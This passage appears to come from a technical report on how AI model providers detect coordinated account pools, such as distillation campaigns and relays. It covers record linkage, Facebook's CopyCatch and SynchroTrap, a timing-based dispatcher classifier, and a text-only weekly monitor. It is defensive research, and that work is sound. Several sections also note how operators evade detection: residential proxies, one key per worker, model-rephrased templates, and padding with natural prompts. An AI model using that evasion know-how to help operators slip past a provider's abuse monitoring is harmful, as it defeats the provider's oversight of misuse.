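Adding log weights is correct only if the signals are independent both among pairs with the same operator and among unrelated pairs. Fellegi and Sunter state this assumption and warn that the weights lose their meaning as probabilities when it fails. For example, Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* notes that once two records agree on the postcode, agreement on the city adds almost nothing.

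Resellers create the same problem for providers. Suppose a reseller sets up accounts for 1,000 small businesses. Each business then controls its own account, but they all connect through the reseller's servers using its client software. Suppose also that 0.2% of unrelated pairs across the whole provider share an exit network, as before, and 0.1% share a client fingerprint. With m at 0.8 for both signals, the factors are 400 and 800.

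If the two signals were independent, two in a million unrelated pairs would match on both, or about 10,000 pairs. The reseller's customers alone form almost 500,000 such pairs, so these matches are about 50 times more common than if the signals were independent, and the combined factor is about 6,300 instead of 320,000. For a pair that also has similar prompts, the corrected odds are 0.03 to 1 instead of 1.6 to 1. Even that may be too high, since the reseller might add the same instructions to all its customers' prompts.

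The most direct correction is to treat related signals as one. Fellegi and Sunter group the parts of an address into a single component and assume independence only between components. A provider can likewise combine network and client software by counting how often unrelated pairs agree on both, on either one, or on neither. Equivalently, the provider can weight the second signal using only pairs that already agree on the first. Among unrelated pairs that share an exit network, about 5% also share the client fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint multiplies the odds of a link by about 16 instead of 800. Log-linear models, which add a term for each important combination of fields, extend this to many signals but need enough data to estimate the extra terms.

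If the provider can identify the common cause, it can limit its comparison to the reseller's customers. They all share the network and the software, so a match on either has a factor of 1. The provider then needs a signal that varies among these customers, such as who pays the reseller, but the reseller probably holds that record.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage is fairly robust to dependence between fields when the files contain enough identifying information. That is plausible for records of people, because names and birthdays clearly separate most pairs. It is less reassuring for accounts that don't share a payment card, because linking them relies on several weak agreements, which often have a common cause.

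### From pairs to groups

The original method judges each pair of accounts separately, so its answers can contradict one another. For example, it may link account A to B and B to C but reject the link between A and C. If the same operator controls A and B, and also B and C, then that operator controls both A and C, so the provider needs a rule for turning pairs into groups.

The usual representation is a graph in which points stand for accounts and lines join related ones. Drawing a line for every pair becomes unwieldy, since 1,000 accounts on one address would need almost 500,000 lines. Giving each card, address or device its own point, and joining it to every account that used it, avoids this. The same 1,000 accounts then need only 1,000 lines.

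This graph also shows hubs, which are attributes shared by so many accounts that they link unrelated ones. A mobile network's address is an example. On one day at Facebook, most internet addresses served fewer than 100 users, but a few served more than 100,000. The rarity rule handles hubs sensibly by giving them less weight. Among 100,000 accounts, a card used by three has a factor of about 33,000, while an address used by 10,000 has a factor of only 10. Deleting every hub would be simpler but would discard useful evidence, because a relay's proxy server can also be a hub.

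He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, look for hubs where suspicious accounts concentrate. They work at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Singapore. Their graph links customers to the merchants and drivers they pay. They take one weak sign of abuse, such as a jailbroken phone, and calculate how far its frequency at each merchant exceeds the normal rate. If 5% of ordinary customers show the sign, about 5 of a merchant's 100 customers should show it. If 60 do, the merchant is about 25 standard deviations above normal. In a past case of promotion abuse, the sign was correct for only 16% of the users it marked. Looking only at merchants at least 10 standard deviations above normal raised this to over 91%, and the method still found more than 99% of the known fraudsters.

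The method depends on an economic constraint that model providers may not be able to use. He and Loh argue that accounts and proxies are cheap to multiply, but places to cash out are scarce because each needs its own identity checks. A fraud ring therefore has to send its money through a few merchants. An operator who misuses a language model obtains text, and doesn't have to send it anywhere the provider can see. The closest equivalents in a provider's records are payment sources and exit networks, and operators can buy more of both.

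Chains of weak links are the other common cause of false merges. The simplest grouping rule groups two accounts if any chain of links connects them. Suppose the provider links every pair of accounts with a shared exit network and similar prompts, and the accounts are spread over 500 networks of 200 accounts each. Each account then has about six false links within its network. If those links fall at random, they join more than 99% of the accounts on each network into one group. The provider would end up with about 500 large groups of unrelated accounts, and most of the real pool would be hidden in one of them.

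A stricter rule adds an account to a group only if it resembles most of the members, or if its average similarity to them is high. Community detection, a family of algorithms for dividing graphs, looks for groups with many more internal links than would occur by chance. For example, two groups of 17 accounts might have 65 links inside each and a single link between them. If the same number of links were placed at random, about half would run between the groups. Because only one does, community detection keeps the groups apart, while the simplest rule would merge them.

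Accounts that are only weakly linked can still belong to the same pool. If the pool of 50 accounts uses three cards, shared by 17, 17 and 16 accounts, about a third of its pairs share a card, which is close to the m of 0.3 in the example. Linking only pairs that agree on all three signals will then tend to split the pool into three groups, one for each card.

Comparing groups can fix this, because there are far fewer groups than accounts. If the strict rule leaves 40 groups, and three of the 780 possible pairs belong together, the prior odds are about 1 to 260 instead of 1 to 4 million. A shared network and similar prompts multiply those odds by 8,000, to about 31 to 1. The hundreds of matching account pairs between two groups should count only once, since a single decision to use one network and one set of prompts can produce all of them. The factor of 8,000 may also be too high for groups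 selected as suspicious, because separate operators often buy from the same proxy sellers. At a factor of 200, the odds would be slightly worse than even.

The provider also needs to record when each account used each attribute, and to link only accounts whose use falls within the same window. Otherwise, it could link an account from January to a stranger's account from June because a broadband company gave one customer's IP address to another in between. The window might be hours for a mobile IP address and years for a bank card. With a short window, an operator that leaves a server idle for a month before assigning it new accounts will appear to be two operators.

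### Two systems from Facebook

The best-documented systems for finding coordinated accounts at scale come from social networks, and both leading examples rely on timestamped links. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for groups of Facebook users who liked the same pages at around the same times. It flags any set of at least n users and m pages in which, for each page, all the users clicked "Like" within one time window. The windows for different pages can be months apart. A relaxed version lets each user miss a few of the pages.

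Finding such groups exactly is computationally intractable in general, so CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes. For each one, it finds the users who liked the same page at about the same time, looks for other pages they have in common, adjusts the time windows and repeats to refine the group. In tests it handled up to 10.4 billion Likes. Facebook kept its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues illustrate how such limits constrain an attacker with limits of 20 users, five pages and one week. An attacker who promotes one page after another with as many accounts as possible can soon add only about three Likes a day to each further page without exposing the group.

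*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to actions users can repeat, such as logging in. Its system, SynchroTrap, records each action as a user, a time and an object. The object is either something the attacker must target, such as a page to promote, or something the attacker has in limited supply, such as an IP address. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

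SynchroTrap then calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair of users, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account logs in ten times from an address, another logs in eight times, and six logins match, the similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. The system discards pairs below a threshold and groups all accounts that the remaining links connect. This simple rule is prone to chains, but Facebook made it safer by setting conservative thresholds and ignoring small groups. Its security team found that in groups of more than 200 accounts, almost every account was malicious.

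In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving a total of more than 2 million accounts across five functions of Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples of these accounts and confirmed 99.0% of those flagged for page Likes, 99.7% of those flagged for Instagram follows, and all of those flagged for logins, photo uploads and app installations. Facebook already had other detectors for three of the functions, but they had missed at least three quarters of the accounts SynchroTrap detected there.

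Cao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how many accounts can evade SynchroTrap while acting on the same object, however many the attacker owns. The limit is very loose. With their example settings of a one-week observation period and one-hour windows, it is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts. The measured results are much better evidence that the system works than this limit.

### What does not carry over to language models

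Both systems depend on an object that the accounts share. Fake Likes have to reach the buyer's page, so the accounts in a campaign all act on that page. Requests to a language model have no such target, because every customer uses the same few models and a campaign can vary its wording. An IP address can still serve as the shared object, but only if the operator reuses addresses, and residential proxies can give each account its own.

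Timing alone cannot replace the missing object. A one-hour window would also match thousands of unrelated customers. A window of a few seconds would match only keys that are active almost simultaneously, but Khilar points out that keys driven by a fixed set of workers take turns, because a worker waiting for an answer on one key cannot send a request on another.

SynchroTrap works partly because ordinary Facebook users act at varied times and from varied places, whereas many of a model provider's best customers are companies that run scripts on a schedule, often with several keys. A minimum group size of 200 would also exclude the pool of 50, though not the much larger pools that Anthropic has reported.

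More recent detectors depend less on a common target. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes FraudSquad, which adds text embeddings to a graph of product reviews to find accounts that both post at the same times and write alike. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) first measures how abnormal total activity was in each time interval, then identifies the accounts that took part in many of the abnormal intervals. A model provider could try this with sudden increases in one kind of request, but this method would not find an operator that uses each account only once.

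### Measuring a grouping without knowing the operators

If the provider knew the true operators, it could score a grouping by its pairs of accounts. Precision is the share of linked pairs that have the same operator, and recall is the share of all same-operator pairs that the grouping links. Splitting the pool of 50 into its three card groups gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 32%. Merging the whole pool with 200 unrelated accounts gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 4%.

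Counting pairs gives large groups too much influence. Suppose the provider correctly links all of one operator's 1,000 accounts but none of the accounts of 20 other operators with 50 each. It has found 95% of the real pairs, but only half of the accounts and one of the 21 operators. Accounts and operators are therefore worth counting as well as pairs.

Nobody has a complete list of operators, so reviewers usually estimate precision from a random sample. Beutel and colleagues had investigators examine 22 of CopyCatch's groups, and all 22 involved fraudulent Likes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13% at 95% confidence.

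Facebook's staff checked whether SynchroTrap's accounts were malicious, not whether each group had a single operator. If the system had merged two spammers' accounts, the measured precision would still have been 100%. A malicious browser extension caused 13 of CopyCatch's 22 groups, so many of those accounts presumably belonged to real people who did not know about the Likes. The distinction hardly matters to a provider that only wants to stop the abuse, but a provider that wants to attribute a campaign or estimate its size needs reviewers to answer the harder question of whether the accounts are under common control.

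Incomplete records of past abuse can make a good method look poor. In a second case, He and Loh searched for credit card fraud using signs that users had disguised their devices. According to police records, only 17% of the users they flagged were fraudsters. After checking unlabelled users by hand, they estimated the true figure to be at least 87%. A provider that treats every account it has not banned as innocent will underestimate its precision in the same way.

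Recall is harder to measure because the missed accounts are not in the results. Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch 20 times from different random starting points. After the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the users caught in each run were new, which suggests that the search had found most of the groups it could find. But repeating the search cannot reveal campaigns that do not fit the definition, since every run misses them.

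They also planted 20 artificial attacks in a synthetic graph. One run found nearly all of the large attacks but few of those that only just met the size limit, and it flagged no innocent users. A provider can plant simulated campaigns in its own traffic, as Khilar did, but this measures recall only for the kinds of operator that the tester has thought of. Simulated campaigns should also be as rare as real ones, but Khilar's were more common.

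The overlap between two detectors' results gives a rough estimate of how many abusive accounts both missed. Suppose one detector finds 400 abusive accounts, another finds 300, and 200 appear on both lists. The second detector found half of the accounts on the first list. If it also found half of all abusive accounts, the total is about 600, of which 100 are on neither list. This assumes that the detectors miss accounts independently of each other. Careless operators are easier for both to find, so the real total is probably higher.

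The provider can also leave one signal out when forming groups and use it as a check. It might group accounts by network, software and prompts, then measure how often accounts in the same group share a card. If they share cards far more often than random accounts with similar networks and software, the groups probably reflect common control. The test is most convincing when no reseller or employer could explain both the original signals and the shared card. The provider can also check the groups against known customers. A company that openly runs ten accounts should appear as one group, while two competing companies on the same cloud host should not be grouped together.

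## Using request timing to detect shared client software

An operator with hundreds of keys needs code, called a dispatcher, to choose which key carries each request. The dispatcher can leave a pattern in the provider's timestamps even when the accounts share no card, address or wording. In the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic saw synchronised traffic and coordinated timing across accounts. This suggested load balancing, in which the operator spreads work across accounts to go faster and avoid detection. Anthropic has tools for identifying coordinated accounts but has not published how they work.

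In November 2026 Khilar published an open method that needs only the key and the start and end times of each request.

### How client software chooses a key

Software that collects answers in bulk usually runs several workers, which are copies of one program running in parallel. Each worker typically runs in a closed loop, meaning it sends a request, waits for the whole answer, pauses briefly and sends the next request. Many relays instead run in an open loop, sending requests without waiting for earlier answers, because their users can send questions at any time.

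The dispatcher may randomly choose a key for each request or go through a list of keys in order. If it uses a list, the workers may all share one counter, so that consecutive requests use consecutive keys, or each worker may keep its own. A sticky dispatcher uses one key for a while before it moves to another.

These patterns are not specific to abuse. The open-source gateway LiteLLM distributes requests randomly by default and offers "least-busy" routing, which picks the endpoint with the fewest active requests, according to its documentation page *Proxy*. New API, a gateway program popular with resellers, can rotate automatically through several keys and skip any that fail. Honest companies use such features to stay within quotas and keep working when one endpoint goes down. Khilar's test clients used LiteLLM's router and OpenAI's own client library, so the patterns come from common tools.

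### Taking turns instead of acting together

Older detectors, such as those that Beutel and colleagues and Cao and colleagues built at Facebook, look for accounts that act at the same moment. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) examined how much such methods depend on the length of the time window for linking accounts. In 14 social media influence campaigns whose accounts researchers had already identified, they linked accounts that reposted the same post within one window. They tried seven window lengths, from ten seconds to a day.

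With the shortest windows, the groups dominated by campaign accounts usually contained few other users. Two campaigns produced such groups in more than 80% of the short windows, but two others produced almost none because their accounts acted more slowly. Longer windows caught more of the slow activity but also mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same things, so no single length suited every campaign.

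A fixed set of workers sharing a larger pool of keys produces nearly the opposite of synchrony. If eight workers share 40 keys, at most eight keys are busy at once, and when one falls idle, the worker that was using it soon starts a request on another. The number of busy keys therefore stays much steadier than it would among 40 unrelated customers.

### The occupancy ratio

Khilar measures this steadiness through occupancy, the number of requests in progress on a key at a given moment. Write Xᵢ for the occupancy of key i, M for the number of keys and N for the pool's total occupancy. The occupancy ratio compares the variance of the total over time with the variances of the separate keys:

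R = Var(N) / [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M)]

If the keys are independent, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so R is 1. If the keys take turns, their fluctuations partly cancel and R is below 1. If they tend to be busy at the same time, R is above 1, which Khilar calls bunching.

We can calculate R for a dispatcher that chooses keys at random if we assume that each of K workers independently has a request in progress a fraction p of the time.

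1. The total N counts how many of the K workers are busy. Its mean is Kp and its variance is Kp(1 − p).
2. Each request in progress is on a given key with probability 1/M. The key's occupancy varies partly because of this random choice and partly because the total varies, so Var(Xᵢ) = Kp(1/M)(1 − 1/M) + Kp(1 − p)/M².
3. Over all M keys, these variances add up to Kp(1 − 1/M) + Kp(1 − p)/M, which simplifies to Kp(1 − p/M).

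Dividing the variance in step 1 by the sum in step 3 gives

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

If eight workers share 40 keys and each is busy 80% of the time, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. The pool has an average of 6.4 requests in progress, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the keys belonged to independent users but each key varied just as much, the standard deviation of the total would be about 2.5.

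R depends mainly on how busy the workers are. The number of workers drops out of the formula, and the number of keys hardly affects the result. If the workers are busy only half the time, R rises to about 0.5, and a script that spends most of its time on other work looks much like a set of independent customers. In an open loop with requests arriving at random, R stays at 1 because no request waits for another to finish.

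The provider can estimate the number of workers separately. If a pool sends two requests per second, and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and pause, eight workers must be running. In two of Khilar's live tests, these estimates came within 0.4 workers of the true number for all ten pools whose workers were always busy.

Slow trends, such as an evening rush, make all keys busier together, which would hide the turn-taking. Khilar therefore also computes R after dividing time into blocks of, for example, 20 seconds and subtracting each block's average. The block length matters, much as the window length does for the older detectors. If a dispatcher stays on each key for a minute, the keys look independent over a few seconds and take turns only over several minutes. The provider can estimate roughly how long the dispatcher stays on a key by comparing R across block lengths.

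### Rings and hand-offs

The occupancy ratio treats every pair of keys alike, which suits a dispatcher that chooses keys at random. With a shared counter, the correlation between two keys depends on how far apart they are in the rotation. Suppose the eight workers together send one request every half-second and every answer takes three seconds. The counter cycles through the 40 keys in 20 seconds, so each key is busy 15% of the time. Key 2 starts half a second after key 1, so the two are busy together 12.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for independent keys, and their correlation is about 0.8. Keys 1 and 20 are never busy together, so their correlation is about −0.2.

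The busy keys form a block of neighbours that moves round the operator's list. Khilar calls this a travelling wave. The provider can recover the order of the list by computing the correlation between every pair of keys and extracting the leading eigenvectors of the resulting table, which are its strongest joint patterns. For a shared counter, the top two eigenvectors place the keys on a circle in the order of the list.

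The ring statistic measures how far the strength of this pattern exceeds chance. To estimate the effect of chance, Khilar shifts each key's timeline by a different random amount and repeats this about 40 times. The shifts preserve each key's rhythm but remove any connection between keys. The statistic is the number of standard deviations between the real result and the shifted ones.

Khilar also used measured answer times and delays to predict the correlation at each distance along the list, without fitting any parameters. The typical error on live data was at most 0.02. A ring appears even when a relay distributes its users' requests with a shared counter, although R is then close to 1.

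If every worker has its own counter, a worker that finishes on key 7 always continues on key 8. Requests on key 8 therefore tend to start just after answers on key 7 end, an event that Khilar calls a hand-off. If the workers share a counter, the others advance it in the meantime, so the worker's next key varies. The successor statistic measures how strongly the hand-offs from each key favour one next key, again in standard deviations above randomly shifted timelines.

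Each of these statistics approximates the most sensitive test for a faint version of the pattern that its dispatcher creates. Khilar's classifier applies them in a fixed order:

1. A ring statistic above 6 means a shared counter. If R is also unusually low, the pool is a closed loop, and otherwise it is a relay.
2. If there is no ring, a successor statistic above 6 means that each worker has its own counter.
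3. If neither applies but R is unusually low, the dispatcher is a shuffle, sticky or least-busy. The classifier chooses between these by comparing R over short and long blocks and by checking how often requests overlap on the same key.
4. Any other pool is "bunching" if R is unusually high and "none" if it is not.

"Unusually" means more than three standard deviations from the average for random groups of ordinary users.

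### Tests on live servers

Khilar ran a small language model on a single graphics processor, behind a gateway that logged every request. Client programs simulated 400 ordinary users, several kinds of campaign and relay, and the legitimate company with its ten keys. Khilar fixed the thresholds in simulation and froze the code before each test. One test with short answers gave these results:

| Pool | R | Ring statistic | Successor statistic | Label |
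|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, random shuffle | 0.10 | 2.8 | −13.0 | Shuffle |
| Campaign, shared counter | 0.12 | 47.9 | −5.0 | Shared counter, closed loop |
| Campaign, one counter per worker | 0.09 | 1.2 | 79.5 | Per-worker counters |
| Relay, shared counter | 1.17 | 50.8 | −9.2 | Shared counter, relay |
| Relay, random keys | 1.07 | 0.8 | −1.7 | None |
| Legitimate company, random shuffle | 0.10 | −3.3 | −7.3 | Shuffle |
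| 40 ordinary users | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | None |

Khilar counts all 12 pools in this test as correctly classified, which is slightly generous because the test classified LiteLLM's least-busy router as sticky. However, in a separate experiment, about 85% of that router's follow-up requests returned to the same key, so "sticky" describes its behaviour better than "least-busy" does.

A harder test used realistic answer lengths and overloaded the server until it repeatedly had to pause requests. The classifier labelled 11 of the 12 pools correctly. It mislabelled the relay with random keys as bunching, because a slow server lengthens everybody's answers at once and makes unrelated keys busy together. This effect can only raise R, so it does not create false turn-taking, and a version of the ratio that counts only the starts of requests avoids it. Rings remained just as strong, although Khilar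 had predicted that they would disappear because the counter now took 28 to 58 seconds to go round. The correlation depends on overlapping answers on neighbouring keys, not on how long a full lap takes.

The last live test used two copies of the model, 742 keys with a quota of 15 requests per minute each, and five dispatchers that Khilar had not used when setting the thresholds. The classifier flagged all five dispatchers. Khilar had predicted the specific label for only two of them, and both predictions were correct. The specific label can be misleading when a dispatcher has a new design. In one pool, all the workers used the same key until the server refused it and then moved together to the next, but the classifier reported a separate counter for each worker.

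Random waits are not enough to hide a shared counter. With waits of up to 15 seconds, the ring statistic was still 24.5, and each worker ran 72% slower. But a pool in which each worker stays on its own key leaves no such pattern.

Khilar wrote all of these campaigns, and the ordinary users were simulations too, so real traffic is a more demanding test.

### False alarms in WildChat

Khilar used 1.96 million requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The requests came from 178,724 disguised internet addresses over 387 days. WildChat does not record when users sent their messages, so Khilar had to estimate the start times. The data is therefore useful only for a rough check on how often unrelated users appear to take turns.

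Over six-hour windows, random groups of users had an average R of 0.98, and none fell below 0.85. Over one-hour windows, about 30% fell below 0.85. Groups of the heaviest users were also a problem, with 3.8% below 0.85 even over six hours. Because the start times are estimates, Khilar treats these figures as an upper limit on the difficulty.

In a scan of 5,528 groups, none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The comparison groups crossed the chosen threshold 2.3 times as often as expected from randomly shifted timelines, so such timelines make chance patterns look rarer than they are. A provider should therefore set its thresholds from its own past traffic.

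### Three hours of Chutes traffic

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a record of one year of traffic from Chutes, a company that runs AI models for other people. The record covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, and includes each request's start and completion times and an anonymous code for each user. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some users who send many requests to many models may be automated applications, proxies or routers.

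Khilar selected three separate hours by a mechanical rule and treated each account as a key. In each hour, between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts sent at least ten requests, and the ten largest accounts produced 77–87% of the traffic. Khilar used one hour for development, then froze the code and ran it once on each of the other two.

Nobody knows which accounts on Chutes belong to campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools with response times taken from the real traffic. In every hour, the classifier labelled 10 of the 11 correctly, including two pools without a detectable pattern, for which the correct label was "none". It always mislabelled the same pool, whose dispatcher stayed on each key for 60 seconds, as a shuffle, but still detected that pool as a group.

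At most one of 200 random groups of light users triggered a false alarm (a label other than "none"), compared with one to eight of 200 for heavier users. The ring or successor statistic exceeded 6 in 4% of heavy groups in one of the two final hours, but in none of them in the other hour. Khilar's target was 1%, so a threshold that works in one hour can be too low in another.

Khilar also found real groups that appear to use shared counters. In the development hour, a search of all 3,014 accounts found 46 that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to one model. If the requests had been assigned at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, and the chance of counts this close together would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The ring statistic was 53.5, and the classifier labelled the group a relay with a shared counter. The identification is convincing because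 the near-equal counts and the travelling wave are separate signs of the same mechanism, but nobody has confirmed who runs the accounts.

The second relay had 56 accounts, which completed 167 to 175 requests each. The planned search missed it, and Khilar found it only afterwards by repeating the search among just the 867 heavier accounts of that hour. This relay is therefore weaker evidence of what the method finds unaided. The same repeated search found 16 accounts that had each sent exactly 273 requests, all at the same moments, with each account using a different model. These accounts look like a test program that sends every prompt to many models for comparison, and the classifier labelled them as bunching. In the remaining hour, Khilar found 12 accounts that seemed to use per-worker counters.

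### Why blind search takes so long

Classifying a pool requires a set of suspects. The search that found the 46 accounts started without suspects and looked for rings among all the accounts at once. On the test servers, this kind of blind search found all 40 keys of a ring among 742 without including any ordinary users. On Chutes, it failed to find the simulated ring in any of the three hours.

The difficulty is chance correlation. Any two unrelated accounts are slightly correlated over a limited period, and these small correlations can combine into patterns that look like rings. The strength of the strongest chance pattern grows with the square root of the number of accounts, N. It shrinks with the square root of the observation time, T, because a longer period gives more independent observations. A ring of strength θ stands out only when

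T > κ² × N × τ / θ²

Here τ is the time over which an account's activity stays similar to itself, a few seconds, and κ is a correction for differences between accounts, which Khilar measured. Doubling the number of accounts doubles the time required, and halving the strength of the ring quadruples it. The formula is an approximation based on a theorem about random matrices and is not itself a theorem.

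With the values from the test servers, κ = 1.9 and τ = 1.56 seconds, Khilar predicts that finding a strong ring among 100,000 keys takes about 3.4 hours, and finding one weakened by random waits takes about 21 hours. These predictions are too optimistic for real traffic. On Chutes, κ was about 3.2 and τ about 5.3 seconds, which raises the predicted times to about 33 hours for the strong ring and more than eight days for the weakened one. For detection to work, the operator would have to keep the same pool and dispatcher running throughout, but Khilar notes that Anthropic's content classifiers often lead to bans on distillation accounts within two hours.

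The formula also explains the failure on Chutes. The simulated rings had a strength of about 2.7, which would require around six hours of data among 3,000 accounts. The two real relays were busier and had strengths of 6.8 and 5.2. Khilar compared the predicted times with the times at which the search found them:

| Relay | Accounts searched | Predicted time | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 accounts | 891 heavier accounts | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
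| 46 accounts | All 3,014 | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | 867 heavier accounts | 29 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | All 3,069 | 102 minutes | Not within the hour |

Khilar made this comparison after seeing the data, but had taken κ from a simulated ring, not from these relays. Three of the four predictions agree well with the results, and the fourth is off by a factor of two. This is reasonable support for the formula at 3,000 accounts, but applying it to 100,000 is a long extrapolation.

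Search time is proportional to the number of accounts searched. A provider could save time by searching only heavy accounts, or only those that use one model, as blocking does in record linkage, but it would then miss rings whose accounts are spread over several sets.

Khilar also tried a search that links two keys when requests on one start within a second of answers ending on the other far more often than expected by chance. This worked fairly well on the test servers but not on Chutes, where the largest accounts finish a request every few milliseconds and so joined unrelated accounts into one group. Khilar recorded 68 predictions before the experiments, and 52 held. More than half of the failures concerned either kind of blind search.

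### Shared machinery, not intent

A positive result means that one program probably distributes requests across the accounts. It does not show what the requests are for, and on the test server the legitimate company looked just like a shuffling campaign. Resellers, teams with shared credentials and services that combine many customers' traffic can produce the same patterns across accounts that have no formal connection.

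Accounts that share client software can belong to different operators. Suppose a gateway lets each customer use their own account with the provider but limits how many requests it sends at once across all customers. When the gateway is busy, one customer's request has to wait for another's to finish, so their accounts could appear to take turns.

The value of a blind alarm therefore depends on how many harmless pools exist. If there is one for every campaign, half of the alarms will point to campaigns, but if there are ten, only about one in eleven will. Keys within one billing organisation do not add to the harmless total, because the provider already knows they belong together. In each of the three Chutes hours, the classifier labelled one group of real accounts as rotating, among a few thousand active accounts. Nobody outside Chutes can tell whether these groups are legitimate, and a provider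 that checks its customers' identities may have fewer such groups.

Khilar advises against automatic enforcement based on timing alone. A provider can use timing to choose which groups to review, and can test a suspected group further by slightly delaying some answers. It can also start with accounts confirmed by another signal and rank the rest by how closely their request times match those of the confirmed accounts.

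## Using the content of requests when metadata does not link them

An operator can give each account its own payment card, address and job queue. Account records and timestamps may then show no link between the accounts, but the provider still has the text of the requests. That text is better evidence of a link when the operator's requests differ more from other customers' requests, and when unrelated customers' requests resemble one another less.

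### Why similar requests are weak evidence

Unrelated people often ask a model the same thing. Research on semantic caching, which saves computation by reusing an old answer when a new question means nearly the same thing, provides figures on repeated questions. According to *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025), the most common 10% of queries about code and documentation make up 45% of that traffic. A cache could answer 55% of code-generation requests from earlier ones, but only 12% of conversational requests and 6% of medical ones. A shared coding question is therefore weak evidence of a link, and a shared medical question is somewhat stronger evidence.

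Near-identical wording is stronger evidence, but it can mislead. *TweakLLM* (2025), another study of caching, notes that safe matches are mostly near-exact repeats or templates that many users share. A prompt from a popular tutorial could therefore link thousands of unrelated accounts. A long template that nobody else uses can identify a campaign. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in its largest reported campaign because they all used one fixed prompt. An operator can avoid being linked this way by having a model rephrase the template for each account.

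Looking for requests that resemble a training dataset does not work well either. After another test had picked out groups of accounts, Khilar ran their requests through a classifier that separates dataset prompts from ordinary chat. The classifier caught no campaigns at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the accounts with the most dataset-like requests each week belonged to ordinary users.

### The benign-coordination barrier

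School classes and company scripts also produce similar prompts, so any search for unusually similar accounts will find some, even in a week without a campaign. To be noticed, a campaign has to look more unusual than any group of ordinary customers that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

To define it exactly, suppose a detector gives every group of accounts a score and raises an alarm when the week's highest score passes a threshold. Let A be the number of accounts and α the false-alarm rate that the provider will accept. The barrier is

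B(α, A) = the smallest τ for which P(highest benign score in the week ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 1%, the highest-scoring group of ordinary users exceeds the barrier B in at most one week out of 100. The detector catches a campaign if and only if the campaign's score is above B.

For a given detector, the barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. A single benign group can raise it a lot. In a simulation with 100 accounts, 20 of them hostile, Khilar's detector caught every campaign until the ordinary users included a cluster of ten accounts roughly three to six times as concentrated as the campaigns, and then it caught none.

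If a campaign stays slightly below the barrier but continues for many weeks, the provider can add up the evidence. The average time to detection is then about

weeks ≈ ln(1/α) / D

where D measures how much the distribution of weekly scores changes when the campaign is present. At α = 1% the numerator is 4.6. An operator who disguises the requests well enough to halve D doubles the waiting time, but does not become invisible unless the traffic matches that of real users exactly. The formula assumes that weeks are independent and that the provider knows both distributions, so a real monitor would take longer.

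### How the query-only monitor works

In October 2026, Khilar published a monitor that uses only the text of requests and the account that sent each one. Khilar developed and tested it on data from WildChat, treating each anonymized IP address as an account. Each week, the monitor looks for a group of accounts whose requests, taken together, are unusual compared with those of groups in past weeks.

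It first condenses each account's requests into a fingerprint. A request x has an embedding φ(x), and the monitor draws a few hundred random directions ω in the space of embeddings. For each direction, it computes

ρ(ω) = sum over the account's requests of exp(−i ω·φ(x))

Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on where the request lies. If an account sends 33 requests on nearly the same topic, the arrows line up and their sum has a length close to 33. If the requests are scattered, the arrows mostly cancel, and the length of the sum is about √33, or 6.

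Some topics are always popular, so the monitor next compares each fingerprint with the traffic of the preceding four weeks:

y = Σ^(−1/2) × (ρ − nμ) / √n

Here n is the account's number of requests, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the arrows for one ordinary request. Subtracting nμ removes what we would expect from a typical account of the same size. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) gives less weight to directions in which ordinary requests vary a lot. If an account's requests are random draws from last month's traffic, only noise remains, however popular its topics are.

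The third step compares accounts by taking the dot product of the vectors y for every pair and storing the results in a matrix C. An entry is large when two accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction. The leading eigenvector of C gives the strongest joint pattern, and the monitor marks the smallest set of accounts that makes up half of the eigenvector's weight as the suspected group.

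The diagonal of this matrix compares each account with itself, so one account with a long vector can outrank a coordinated campaign. Suppose 50 campaign accounts each have a vector of length 2, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. Their joint pattern has a strength of 2² × (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 102. A student who asks only about chemistry, with a vector of length 8, has a strength of 64 alone, so the campaign ranks first. If the operator replaces half of each campaign account's requests with natural prompts, the length of each campaign vector falls to about 1 and the strength of the pattern to about 26, so the monitor selects the student instead.

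Khilar's solution, called hollowing, is to delete the diagonal and scale every account's vector to length 1:

R = Δ^(−1/2) × (YYᵀ − Δ) × Δ^(−1/2)

Each row of Y is one account's vector minus the average of all the accounts' vectors, which removes any shift that all accounts share that week. Δ contains the diagonal of YYᵀ. In the example, the student's strength falls to 0, and the campaign's is 49 × 0.5, or about 25, with or without padding. In practice, padding also adds noise, which lowers the correlation somewhat.

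The monitor then compares how concentrated the selected group's requests are at two scales, and gives a high score if the group concentrates on a broad topic but contains few near-duplicates. Khilar expected this to single out generated training data, because distillers usually remove duplicates from it, but the experiments contradicted this. Campaigns that used mathematics questions written by people set off the test more often (94% of the time) than those that used generated ones (79%). Changes in the number of users and in overall traffic largely cancel out of the score, because it compares two measurements of the same group.

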